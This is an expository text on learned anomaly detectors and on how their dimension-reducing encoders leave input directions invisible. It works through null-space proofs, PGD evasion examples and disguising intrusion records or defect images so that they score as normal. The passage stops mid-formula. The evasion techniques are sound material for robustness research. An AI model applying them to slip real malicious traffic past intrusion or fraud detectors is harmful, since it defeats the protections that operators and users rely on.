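# Dimension reduction and adversarial evasion of learned anomaly detectors

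## How learned anomaly detectors work and what evading one means

An anomaly detector compares each new input with examples of ordinary behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Banks run detectors on card payments, companies on network traffic, and manufacturers on photographs of finished parts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and much of the work in the field is on how to measure that deviation. Part of a learned detector is a neural network, the encoder, which maps an input of d numbers to an embedding of D numbers, where D is usually much smaller than d. This reduction makes the method workable on images and network logs, but it also discards information, and an attacker who works out what the encoder discards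 may be able to hide an anomaly there. Evasion means choosing or altering an input, after training, so that the detector scores an anomaly as normal.

### Why detectors learn from normal data alone

Engineers usually build an anomaly detector by fitting a model to normal data (meaning ordinary, not normally distributed) and treating any large departure from the model as suspicious. They rarely have enough anomalies to train a classifier to separate them from normal inputs. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, point out that anomalies are rare, stay unknown until they happen, and don't resemble each other. A burglary and a traffic accident, for example, are both anomalies in surveillance video but look nothing alike. Producing anomalies on purpose is seldom practical either, since in a factory it can mean destroying a machine.

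Researchers disagree about what to call this set-up. Pang and colleagues call it "semi-supervised" because someone has certified the training examples as clean. Ruff and colleagues find the term confusing and treat the set-up as practically unsupervised, because data certified as entirely clean is rare.

The encoder is trained without anomalies, so its training does not specifically favor keeping the features that set anomalies apart. Pang and colleagues list it as an assumption that the embedding keeps those features anyway.

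### From input to alarm

Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *MemStream*, describe a detector for streams of records, such as network traffic, that is simple enough to follow from end to end. They first train a denoising autoencoder on a small batch of normal records. This is a pair of networks: the encoder turns a record with added random noise into an embedding, and the decoder tries to rebuild the clean record from that embedding. They then run the normal records through the encoder and store the resulting embeddings in a memory. When a new record x arrives, the detector computes its embedding z = f(x), finds the K stored embeddings nearest to z, and takes a weighted average of the K distances:

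$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,\lVert z-\hat z_i\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $\hat z_i$ is the i-th nearest stored embedding, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute differences, and γ sets how much the more distant neighbours count. At γ = 0, only the nearest counts. If the anomaly score s(x) falls below a threshold, the record passes as normal and its embedding replaces the oldest one in the memory, so the detector adapts as ordinary traffic changes.

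Where to put the threshold depends on the consequences of errors and on staffing. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a fraud department whose analysts can handle k alarms a day, which in effect puts the threshold at the k-th highest score. A card company that blocks the card at every alarm has to limit false alarms first, because each one angers a customer. In both cases, an attacker only needs a score just under the threshold, even if the activity still looks somewhat unusual.

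### Three ways to compute the score

*Distance between embeddings.* The plainest nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new embedding to the closest entry of the memory M:

$$s(x)=\min_{m\in M}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(f(x),m\big)$$

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies an image detector of this type that needs only a few reference photographs, four in the main tests. A pretrained image network, DINOv2, divides each photograph into small squares and computes an embedding for each. The detector measures the distance from each embedding in a new photograph to the nearest reference embedding, then averages the largest 1% of those distances so that the intact surface doesn't mask a small scratch.

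Deep SVDD (the letters stand for support vector data description) does without a memory and uses a single centre c:

$$s(x)=\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2$$

Its training reduces the average of this same quantity over the normal data. Ruff and colleagues note that an encoder can achieve this trivially by sending every input to c, which gives a perfect training loss but detects nothing. Designers add constraints to rule this out. Milder versions are harder to exclude, because the objective pulls embeddings together and the training data contains only normal inputs.

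*Reconstruction error.* Here the detector keeps the decoder g and measures how badly the autoencoder copies its input:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$$

The rationale for detecting anomalies with an autoencoder is that an embedding of few numbers has room only for the regularities of normal data, so the autoencoder should reconstruct anomalies poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) dispute this in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* and give examples of inputs far from all training data that an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

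*Estimated density.* The detector estimates how probable each input is under normal behaviour and scores improbable ones highly:

$$s(x)=-\log \hat p(x)$$

The estimate $\hat p$ can be as simple as one Gaussian fitted to the data. More flexible classical estimates need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which is a reason to estimate the density of the embedding instead and use $-\log \hat p(f(x))$ as the anomaly score. Normalizing flows, by contrast, are invertible networks with D = d, so they never map two inputs to the same point. Ruff and colleagues report that they still often assign high density to anomalies, so keeping every input distinct is evidently not enough to make a good detector.

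### Two numbers squeezed into one

Suppose a monitor records two numbers per user each minute: x, the number of connections in hundreds, and y, the number of failed logins. In the normal data, x varies around 1 and y stays near 0. If an encoder can output only one number, the best choice is x, because y hardly varies among normal users and so barely distinguishes them. The encoder is then f(x, y) = x.

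An ordinary minute, (1, 0), now has the embedding 1. So does (1, 50), a minute in which somebody is guessing passwords. Two different inputs with the same embedding form a collision. They have the same distance to every stored embedding and to any centre, and the same density in the embedding, so no threshold separates them. The inputs (1.01, 50) and (1, 0) form a near-collision because they are far apart but their embeddings differ by only 0.01. At any realistic threshold, the detector classifies both the same way. Ruff and colleagues mention that compression in deep detectors produces such "blind spots".

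Reconstruction error does catch this case. If the decoder turns the embedding x back into (x, 0), the copy of (1, 50) is (1, 0) and the squared error is 2500. The embedding drops y, but the score compares the copy with the original input, which still contains y.

The encoder in this example is a linear map, multiplication by the one-row matrix (1 0). The null space of a linear map is the set of input changes that the map sends to zero, here every change of the form (0, t). Real encoders are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. Their neurons apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its z is positive. Bhatia and colleagues write each ReLU layer as multiplication by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Inputs that activate the same neurons therefore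 go through the same matrices, so the whole network acts on them as one linear map plus a constant. Such a set of inputs is called a linear region.

The network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) outputs 2x wherever x is larger than the absolute value of y, because both neurons are active there. Changing y within this region has no effect, so the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both give 2. At (1, 50) the second neuron is off and the output is 51. Moving along an invisible direction in a ReLU network is therefore guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only within the same linear region, although an encoder whose output dimension D is smaller than its input dimension d has at least one such direction in every region.

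### Measuring detection

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that this area equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. If two anomalies score 5 and 9 and three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 6, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

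Values below 50% mean that the detector ranks anomalies as more ordinary than normal data, and this can happen without an attacker. Ruff and colleagues compared older detectors in 2020. On handwritten digits with artificial fog, an autoencoder scored 100%, while a deep one-class detector (the family that includes Deep SVDD) scored 17.4%. On photographs of carpet with real defects, the autoencoder scored 36.8% and the one-class detector scored 90.6%.

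AUROC has a weakness that matters for security, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use because they flood operators with alarms. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) argues that performance at low false-alarm rates usually matters most, since anomalies are sparse. AUROC is also harder to interpret under attack. The standard test that Khan and Krawczyk use both lowers the scores of anomalies and raises those of normal inputs, so the resulting AUROC combines evasion with induced false alarms and cannot be read as the share of anomalies that went undetected.

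### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker knows

Evasion changes the input without changing the detector, while poisoning changes the data the detector learns from. In a detector that updates itself, evasion can also lead to poisoning, because an anomaly that scores below the threshold enters the memory and makes similar anomalies look familiar. Bhatia and colleagues simulated this on network-intrusion records by placing one known anomaly in the memory at the start. With a loose threshold and a score based on the single nearest neighbour, AUROC was 77.1%. Averaging equally over three neighbours raised it to 88.8%, and a suitable threshold gave 93.3% even without averaging.

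Attackers also differ in what they know, so a robustness figure means little without knowing which kind of attacker was tested. A white-box attacker has the encoder, its weights and the scoring rule. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, or build a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the original. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for medical systems on data from a selected group of patients, and the share of attacks caught rose by 16.2% against black-box attackers but by only 3.93% against white-box ones.

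Tests normally also set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. For images, this measure is usually the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately. *PatchGuard* (2025), for instance, gives results for budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. The larger budget allows each colour value to change by up to eight steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%.

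Within the budget, the standard way to search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick for image classifiers. For evasion each step is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each input number would raise the score, and moves each number a small step α in the opposite direction. The attacker then applies Π, which brings the result back within the budget ε if it is outside, and repeats the process. In the login example, with centre 1, the score is (x − 1)². Suppose the attacker starts at (4, 50), where the score is 9, with a threshold of 2, steps of 0.5 and a budget of 2. Four steps lower x to 2 and the score to 1, which is below the threshold,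 so the detector raises no alarm. The gradient with respect to y is zero throughout, so the number of failed logins stays at 50.

PGD can miss better solutions. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and got very similar final losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They did not rule out isolated better solutions. Nearest-neighbour detectors are also difficult for gradient-based attacks because the nearest neighbour can change abruptly as the input changes, which makes the gradient too noisy to follow. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distance and followed that network's gradient instead.

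### Moving a normal input, or disguising a harmful one

Evasion can refer to two attacks with quite different requirements, which discussions often conflate. In the first, the attacker starts from a normal input and moves it as far as possible without changing the verdict, for example from (1, 0) to (1, 50). The theorem of Bhatia and colleagues on undetectable changes is of this kind, since it concerns perturbations of a normal record. In the second, the attacker starts from something harmful that the detector would flag and disguises it. Khan and Krawczyk do this to photographs of defective parts by moving the embeddings of damaged squares towards the stored normal ones.

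An attacker who disguises an input must keep it harmful. The password guesser at (4, 50) could lower x to 2 without weakening the attack, because the harm lay in y, which the encoder ignores. An attacker at (4, 0) who wants to flood the server with connections must also lower x to 2 to get under the threshold, but doing so halves the flood, and changing y does not help. So a proof that some change goes unnoticed does not show that any particular harmful input can pass. That depends on whether the harm lies along the directions that the encoder discards.

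For images, the perturbation budget is a reasonable proxy for this condition, since a visible crack is still a crack after every pixel value changes by at most 3%. In network traffic and software, the size of a change is not a usable proxy, because changing one byte can stop a malicious program from running, while adding thousands may not affect how it works.

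## Why an embedding smaller than its input leaves some changes invisible

When an encoder outputs fewer numbers than it takes in, some changes to the input have no effect on the embedding, and a detector that scores only the embedding cannot detect them. The simplest case is a linear encoder, which multiplies the input by a matrix W with D rows and d columns. Adding a change δ to an input x gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, so the embedding stays the same whenever Wδ = 0. This condition is a set of D linear equations in d unknowns, and each equation removes at most one degree of freedom. If D is smaller than d, the solutions, which form the null space of W, therefore include at least d − D independent directions.

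With three input numbers and two output numbers, for example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The embedding of x = (1, 1, 1) is (2, 2). A change δ is invisible only if δ₁ + δ₃ = 0 and δ₂ + δ₃ = 0, so it must be a multiple of (1, 1, −1). Adding t(1, 1, −1) to x gives (1 + t, 1 + t, 1 − t), and both outputs are (1 + t) + (1 − t) = 2 for every t. At t = 1000 the input is (1001, 1001, −999), which is far from (1, 1, 1), but the embedding is still (2, 2).

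Some detectors use linear encoders. *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (Bhatia, 2022) tests a version of MemStream that replaces the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the training data varies most. This version reduces each record to 8 numbers. A record from KDDCUP99, a widely used set of network-intrusion data, has 121 numbers after preprocessing, so the encoder leaves changes in at least 113 independent directions invisible. The training data varies least in these directions, so a change of a given size is more unusual there than anywhere else. The failed logins in the earlier two-number example lay in such a direction.

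### The proof for ReLU encoders

Bhatia and colleagues extend the argument to ReLU networks in Proposition 2 of the MemStream paper. They take an encoder f with fixed weights and D smaller than d, and a normal record x with some distance r around it within which every input activates the same neurons. Such a distance exists for every record that does not lie exactly on the border between two linear regions. They then show that some change δ of length exactly r has the following property for every stored embedding m and every threshold β:

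$$\lVert f(x)-m\rVert_1<\beta\ \Longrightarrow\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-m\rVert_1<\beta$$

If the detector accepts x, it also accepts x + δ. The same δ works for every memory and every threshold, so refreshing the memory or tightening the threshold does not block x + δ as long as x still passes.

The proof begins by writing the network as a product of matrices. Layer l multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_l and then by S_l, the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks the active neurons. With L layers,

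$$f(x)=S_L(x)\,W_L\cdots S_2(x)\,W_2\,S_1(x)\,W_1\,x$$

Within distance r of x all the S_l stay the same, so the whole product collapses into a single matrix M with D rows and d columns, and for any change δ of length r or less

$$f(x+\delta)=M(x+\delta)=Mx+M\delta$$

M has fewer rows than columns, so some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = 0. Scaling v to length r gives δ = rv/‖v‖, which still satisfies Mδ = 0 and keeps x + δ inside the region. Therefore f(x + δ) = Mx = f(x), and the two inputs get the same anomaly score.

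Bhatia and colleagues leave out the constants (biases) that most networks add in each layer, but including them changes little. On a linear region, the biases combine into one constant vector c, so f(x) = Mx + c, and c cancels when f(x) is subtracted from f(x + δ). The same argument covers max-pooling, which outputs only the largest number in each group, because it is linear as long as the same entry stays the largest. MemStream also rescales every record before encoding it, using a stored mean and standard deviation. Rescaling is reversible, so it affects which changes to the raw record are invisible but not how many independent ones there are.

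### How far the input can move

The proposition only covers changes up to length r, but some encoders miss certain changes of any length. If the first layer has fewer neurons than the input has numbers, its weight matrix W₁ has a null space containing nonzero vectors. Adding any of these vectors to the input x leaves W₁x unchanged, so every later layer receives the same numbers. This holds whichever neurons are active and whatever the biases and activation function are.

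*Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) defines the null space of a nonlinear network as the set of vectors v with f(x + av) = f(x) for every input x and every number a. The paper proves that this set includes the null space of W₁ and argues that in most cases it contains nothing else. MemStream's default encoder has one layer, with D = 2d. Shrinking that layer below d would therefore make some arbitrarily large changes invisible, which is worse than the proposition implies.

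An encoder can also have enough neurons in its first layer and reduce the dimension only in a later one. An example is f(x) = W ReLU(x), where W is the matrix from the example above and the first layer only applies ReLU to each of the three inputs. If we again start at (1, 1, 1) and add t(1, 1, −1), all three inputs stay positive while t lies between −1 and 1, and the embedding stays at (2, 2). At t = 2 the input is (3, 3, −1). ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the changes no longer cancel and the embedding becomes (3, 3). The change is therefore invisible only inside the linear region, and even there the proposition's bound is conservative. It requires r to be below 1, because the nearest border is at distance 1 from the starting point, but the invisible change can reach a length of √3, or about 1.73.

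An attacker can often get past the border of the linear region by changing direction. At (2, 2, 0) the third neuron switches off, and from there on lowering the third input has no effect. The input (2, 2, −1000) therefore also has the embedding (2, 2) and collides with (1, 1, 1). The linear region limits how far the attacker can go in a straight line, but does not by itself limit how far apart two colliding inputs can be.

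Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe additions to the input that exploit the null space of any layer. With ReLU between the layers, only additions from the first layer's null space are guaranteed to leave the output unchanged at any length, as the example shows. They used the null space defensively, treating the share of an input that falls into it as a sign that the input is an outlier. A detector can then examine the part of the input that its network discards.

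### A picture that people and the network classify differently

Li and Short also show how much of an input can disappear this way. They trained a fully connected network to classify handwritten digits. Its first layer reduces the 784 pixels to 32 numbers, which leaves a null space of 752 dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, finds this null space from the first layer's weights alone.

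They then split each image into the part that lies in the null space and the part that does not. Most of what a person recognises was in the null-space part, and the other part looked like noise. Combining the null-space part of a 7 with the other part of a 2 produced what looks like a somewhat grainy 7, which the network classified as a 2 with 99.9% confidence.

Pixel values have a fixed range, and adding the two parts at full strength could exceed it. Li and Short therefore scaled the part from the 2 down to 20% of its strength and the part from the 7 to 51%. They had trained the network on dimmed images as well as the originals so that it could classify them too. In a test on pictures of clothes, dimming reduced the network's confidence. The network classified a picture that looks like trousers as a shirt with only 86.4% confidence, exactly the confidence it gives the same shirt dimmed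 to 20% without any trousers added.

The experimenters tested a classifier they had prepared for the purpose. An anomaly detector would give the combined picture the score of a dimmed normal image, and might well flag it if the detector had learned only from images at full contrast. To avoid this, an attacker would need an invisible part that fits into the pixel range with less dimming.

Li and Short point out that adding such pictures to the training data cannot remove the weakness, because the layer sizes fix the minimum number of invisible directions. Retraining does change which directions are invisible. In their tests, two networks with null spaces of the same size discarded different parts of the same images, so an attacker needs the target detector's first-layer weights, or a good estimate of them.

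Image encoders seldom start with such a narrow layer. Convolutional networks begin by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. One 3-by-3 kernel without padding at the edges turns a 28-by-28 image into 26 by 26 numbers, and Li and Short calculate that it usually has a null space of 784 − 676 = 108 dimensions. But a layer normally has several kernels, and a change is invisible only if it lies in every kernel's null space. They consider it unlikely that six kernels would share such a direction. If padding makes the output as large as the image, even a single kernel almost never has a null space. Convolutional encoders therefore tend to lose dimensions in later layers, where the straight-line limit applies.

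*Catch-Only-One* (2025) applies the first-layer argument to vision transformers too. These networks cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers. If the matrix reduced them to 384, there would be at least 384 independent directions in which a patch could change without affecting the output. A matrix with 768 or more outputs may leave no such directions.

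### What the proposition does not establish

Bhatia and colleagues describe x + δ as an undetectable anomaly. The proof, though, makes no use of any definition of an anomaly. All it establishes is that x + δ differs from a normal record by a distance r, which may be harmless, and a good encoder ought to disregard some differences. The encoder

$$f(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)=|x|+|y|$$

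has d = 2 and D = 1, so the proposition applies to it. Suppose that normal inputs lie close to (0, 0) and that the memory contains the single embedding 0. The normal input (0.1, 0.1) has the embedding 0.2, and its invisible changes lead to points such as (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Those are just as ordinary as the starting point. Every input with the embedding 0.2 lies on a small diamond around the origin, and anything far from the origin gets a high score. This encoder has collisions almost everywhere, and the detector still misses nothing.

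Every detector ends by reducing its input to one number, so collisions between inputs are not a flaw in themselves. They matter when a harmful input collides with a normal one, and counting dimensions alone cannot show that this happens.

The proposition also gives no lower bound on r. In the |x| + |y| encoder, a normal input at (0.01, 0.01) can move invisibly only as far as (0.02, 0) or (0, 0.02). Large networks can have very many linear regions, so r may be above zero but too small to matter in practice. This limit disappears if the first layer is narrow. Otherwise, the only way to find out how large a given detector's regions are around normal data is to measure them.

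A more practical objection is that inputs may be limited to certain values. If the inputs in the three-number example are counts, they must be non-negative whole numbers, so t can only be −1, 0 or 1. Of the infinitely many collisions on the line, only (0, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 0) remain.

Categorical fields restrict the attacker further. A network record may have one of three protocols, which engineers usually one-hot encode as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). An invisible direction that adds 0.3 to the first number and subtracts 0.1 from the second does not correspond to any possible record. KDDCUP99 has 34 continuous fields and 7 categorical ones, and one-hot encoding turns those 7 into 87 of the 121 numbers.

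If an attacker can adjust only the 34 continuous values, only the corresponding 34 columns of M matter, and the counting argument guarantees an invisible change only if D is below 34. When D is about 60, half the input dimension, the proposition still applies to the full list of 121 numbers, but it does not guarantee a change that leaves the categories alone. Such a change may still exist, for example if many neurons are inactive near the record. The PCA encoder with 8 outputs leaves at least 34 − 8 = 26 independent invisible directions within the continuous fields. Changes along these directions must still keep each field within its range and preserve any relations between fields, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts.

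Bhatia repeats the proof in the thesis and calls the construction "unique to the case of d > D". That is correct for the counting step, since only a matrix with fewer rows than columns must have a nontrivial null space. But other matrices can have one too, for instance when inactive neurons turn some of their rows into zeros, so choosing D ≥ d does not guarantee that every change is visible. The thesis presents the result only as one reason to choose D ≥ d. That reason is sound, because making D smaller than d guarantees collisions in every linear region, while D ≥ d may avoid them.

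### What happened when the embedding size varied

Bhatia and colleagues ran MemStream on KDDCUP99 with four values of the embedding size D. This was an ablation, a test that changes one design choice to see how much it matters.

| Embedding size | AUROC |
|---|---|
| D = d/2 | 95.1% |
| D = d | 92.8% |
| D = 2d | 98.0% |
| D = 5d | 98.3% |

The two widest embeddings did best, which fits the advice to avoid small ones, but the other results do not fit the null-space explanation. If invisible changes were limiting the detector, accuracy should rise when D goes from d/2 to d, because the guaranteed null space disappears at d. Instead, it fell by 2.3 points. Accuracy improved between d and 2d, where the counting argument gives no basis for a prediction. Wider embeddings may give the nearest-neighbour search more features to compare, but a single dataset is weak evidence for either explanation.

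The anomalies in this test came unaltered from the dataset, so no one had moved them along invisible directions to evade the detector. Bhatia and colleagues also treated the attack records in KDDCUP99 as the normal class, so the detector learned what attacks look like and had to flag ordinary traffic. The figures fairly measure whether the detector can tell the two kinds of records apart, but not whether an intruder could pass as an ordinary user or whether a larger D would make that harder. Answering those questions would require attacking the same detector at each embedding size, with the same budget and the same rules about valid records.

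### Continuous encoders of any kind

Some encoders replace ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and these encoders have no linear regions. The null-space argument still works if the first layer is narrower than the input. Otherwise, a theorem from topology gives a weaker result that covers every continuous encoder, meaning any encoder whose output doesn't jump as the input changes gradually.

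By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map that assigns D numbers to each point of a D-dimensional sphere gives the same D numbers to at least one pair of opposite points. For example, the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, so at any moment some pair of opposite points on the Earth's surface has the same temperature and air pressure, assuming that both vary continuously.

To apply it to an encoder f with D smaller than d, pick any input x and any distance r. A D-dimensional sphere needs D + 1 dimensions of space around it, and the input has at least that many, so a sphere of radius r fits around x. By the theorem, some direction u of length 1 satisfies

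$$f(x+ru)=f(x-ru)$$

For every x and every r, the inputs x + ru and x − ru lie 2r apart and have the same embedding. Collisions therefore occur close to every input, and colliding inputs can also be arbitrarily far apart.

The proof is short for D = 1, but the general case needs more advanced tools. Let u move around a circle, and let g(u) = f(x + ru) − f(x − ru). After half a turn, the two points have swapped places, so g has the same magnitude as at the start but the opposite sign. Since g is continuous, it must be zero somewhere along the way, and there the two points have the same embedding.

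The theorem has a serious gap when applied to evasion. It guarantees that two opposite points share an embedding, but not that either shares one with x. In the |x| + |y| encoder, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have the embedding 7, as the theorem requires for some opposite pair on that circle. Both points are far from the normal data and set off the alarm, and no other input has the same embedding as (0, 0). This does not contradict the MemStream proposition, which does not apply at (0, 0) because that point lies on a border between linear regions.

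The result requires the map to be continuous. A discontinuous map can pack two numbers into one without giving any two pairs the same output, by interleaving their digits so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. But this map can send nearly identical pairs to outputs that are much farther apart. For example, (0.4999, 0.0000) becomes 0.40909090, while (0.5000, 0.0000) becomes 0.50000000. A detector using this map would raise false alarms at harmless variations.

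*Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (Lui, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. The paper studies search systems that return every item whose embedding is close to the query's, and a nearest-neighbour detector accepts inputs in much the same way. In terms of detection, no map into fewer dimensions, continuous or not, can both keep similar inputs together and keep dissimilar ones out at every point in a region.

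They also estimate how bad the mixing becomes. Suppose that the possible inputs fill a ball of dimension n and radius R, that inputs count as similar within a distance ρ, and that the detector accepts embeddings within a tolerance τ of a stored one. Suppose also that the encoder stretches no distance by more than a factor L. Then at some embedding the share of accepted inputs that really are similar is at most, for small τ, approximately

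$$\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-D}{2}+1\right)\Gamma\!\left(\frac D2+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac n2+1\right)}\left(\frac{\rho}{R}\right)^{n-D}\left(\frac{L\rho}{\tau}\right)^{D}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Setting τ = Lρ makes the tolerance just wide enough to accept every similar input. With n = 10 and ρ a tenth of R, an embedding of 8 numbers then gives a share of at most about 0.2%. With an embedding of 2 numbers, it is about two in a billion.

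Those figures are for the worst embedding, which may be far from any normal data. Lui and colleagues prove a similar bound for most inputs in certain feedforward networks, but they assume inputs are spread evenly over the ball, and normal data is far from evenly spread. The bound for typical inputs does not hold for continuous maps in general once D is larger than 1.

They add that n should be the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which it varies, and that using the full input dimension would make the bound misleadingly low. Records with 121 numbers may vary in only ten or so independent ways under normal conditions, so an encoder with D far below 121 could still give every normal record its own embedding. That is reassuring for search, where queries resemble the stored data, but an attacker has no reason to change a record only in the ways normal records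 vary. For evasion, the relevant comparison is between D and the number of independent changes the attacker can make, which in KDDCUP99 could be as high as 34 in the continuous fields alone.

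## How much of an anomaly an attacker must give up as the dimensions change

An attacker often starts with a particular anomaly a, such as the record of a break-in, and wants the detector to give it the same embedding as some normal input x. Changing the anomaly to achieve this may remove part of what made it useful to the attacker. If the encoder is linear, a short calculation gives the smallest change that works and the part of the anomaly that remains.

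### The smallest change that hides an anomaly

Let W again be the encoder's matrix, with D rows and d columns. The difference a − x splits into two perpendicular parts, a vector u built from the rows of W and a vector n in the null space. Their squared lengths add up:

$$a-x=u+n,\qquad Wn=0,\qquad \lVert a-x\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2$$

Subtracting u from a gives the disguised anomaly x + n, which has the same embedding as x because W(x + n) = Wx. This is the shortest change that produces that embedding, since any other differs from −u by a nonzero vector in the null space of W, which is perpendicular to u and so makes the change longer. The attacker therefore has to give up only u and can keep all of n.

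The normal input x = (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly a = (4, 1, 1) differ by (3, 0, 0). For the earlier matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), this difference splits into u = (2, −1, 1) and n = (1, 1, −1). Subtracting u from a gives (2, 2, 0), which has the same embedding as x, (2, 2). The attacker has given up a component of length √6 ≈ 2.45, or 82% of the original distance of 3. The disguised anomaly is still √3 ≈ 1.73 away from x, or 58% of the original distance. The percentages add up to more than 100 because only the squares of the lengths add up.

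An attacker may prefer a larger change if the smallest one reduces the harm. If the harm depends on the first number, the change above cuts that number from 4 to 2. Changing only the other two numbers gives (4, 4, −2), which also has the embedding (2, 2) but keeps the first number at 4. This change is longer, 4.24 instead of 2.45, and it is impossible if the inputs are counts, which cannot be negative.

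An attacker generally needs at least D adjustable inputs to match a chosen D-dimensional embedding exactly. An attacker who can change only the 34 continuous fields of KDDCUP99 can therefore usually do this when D = 8 but not when D = 60.

Most attackers don't need an exact match, though, because the detector accepts embeddings that are merely close. They can also choose whichever normal input makes u shortest. If the rows of W are perpendicular and of length 1, the distance between the embeddings of a and x equals the length of u, so with a tolerance of τ, the attacker only has to shorten u to τ.

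### What a random projection leaves intact

Suppose W projects onto D directions chosen at random, without regard to the data. On average, u then accounts for D/d of the squared length of a − x. If we rotate the space so that the chosen directions become the first D coordinate axes, a − x points in a random direction. The squares of its d coordinates then all have the same average and add up to its squared length, so the first D account for D/d of it on average. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derive the same share for a projection that keeps D randomly chosen coordinates.

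The distance given up is typically about √(D/d) of the total, and the distance left is about √(1 − D/d):

| Input size d | Embedding size D | Distance given up | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 20% | 98% |
| 121 | 8 | 26% | 97% |
| 121 | 60 | 70% | 71% |
| 121 | 121 | 100% | 0% |

Individual projections stay close to these values unless D is tiny. With d = 784 and D = 32, the attacker must give up between 14% and 25% of the distance for about 95% of random projections. Because the distance given up grows with the square root of D, doubling it requires an embedding with four times as many dimensions. At D = d, an exact match requires turning a into x itself.

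### Why trained encoders differ from random ones

Training chooses the directions based on the normal data, so the share can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for a given anomaly. With PCA, an anomaly that exaggerates ordinary variation, such as an unusually large number of connections, lies mostly along the directions that the encoder keeps, and the attacker has to give up nearly all of it. If the anomaly is in a field that hardly varies among normal records, as with the failed logins, the attacker has to give up almost none of it. D/d is therefore a baseline for comparison, not a prediction about any trained detector.

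In *AutoSciDACT*, Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025) showed this difference using synthetic data in which only some dimensions separated the classes. They added up to 30 dimensions of pure noise and rotated the whole space at random, so that the raw inputs mixed the useful dimensions with the noise. They then held back one class as the anomaly and trained encoders on labelled examples of the others. As the number of noise dimensions grew, a standard distance-based test quickly lost sensitivity on the raw inputs but kept it on the trained embeddings, whose size stayed fixed. A random projection of fixed size would have kept a shrinking share of the useful dimensions.

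An attacker facing such an encoder would probably have to give up most of any anomaly in the useful dimensions, but could change the noise dimensions almost freely. The known classes determine which dimensions count as useful, so the encoder could discard a harmful difference that never helped to tell those classes apart.

Training may also leave an encoder sensitive to directions in which the data never varies. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, every update is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting value unless training also shrinks all weights. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* similarly proves that, in two-layer ReLU networks, a larger gap between the number of input dimensions and the intrinsic dimension of the data makes the network more vulnerable to changes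 that lead away from the data, without hurting performance on ordinary data. An attacker could use such directions to steer the embedding back to normal without changing the harmful fields, as in the (4, 4, −2) example.

### Accidental collisions are rare, deliberate ones are easy

A random projection that discards 96% of the squared length may sound like a poor basis for a detector, but it works well on anomalies that nobody has altered. The reason is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It states that, for n points fixed in advance and an error ε between 0 and 1, a random projection scaled up by √(d/D) very probably changes every distance between the points by at most a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

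$$D\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where C is a constant. The input dimension d does not appear in the condition. Since every distance shrinks by about the same factor, an anomaly that was unusually far from the normal data stays unusually far from it.

A standard bound from proofs of the lemma gives the chance of an accidental near-collision. For any β between 0 and 1,

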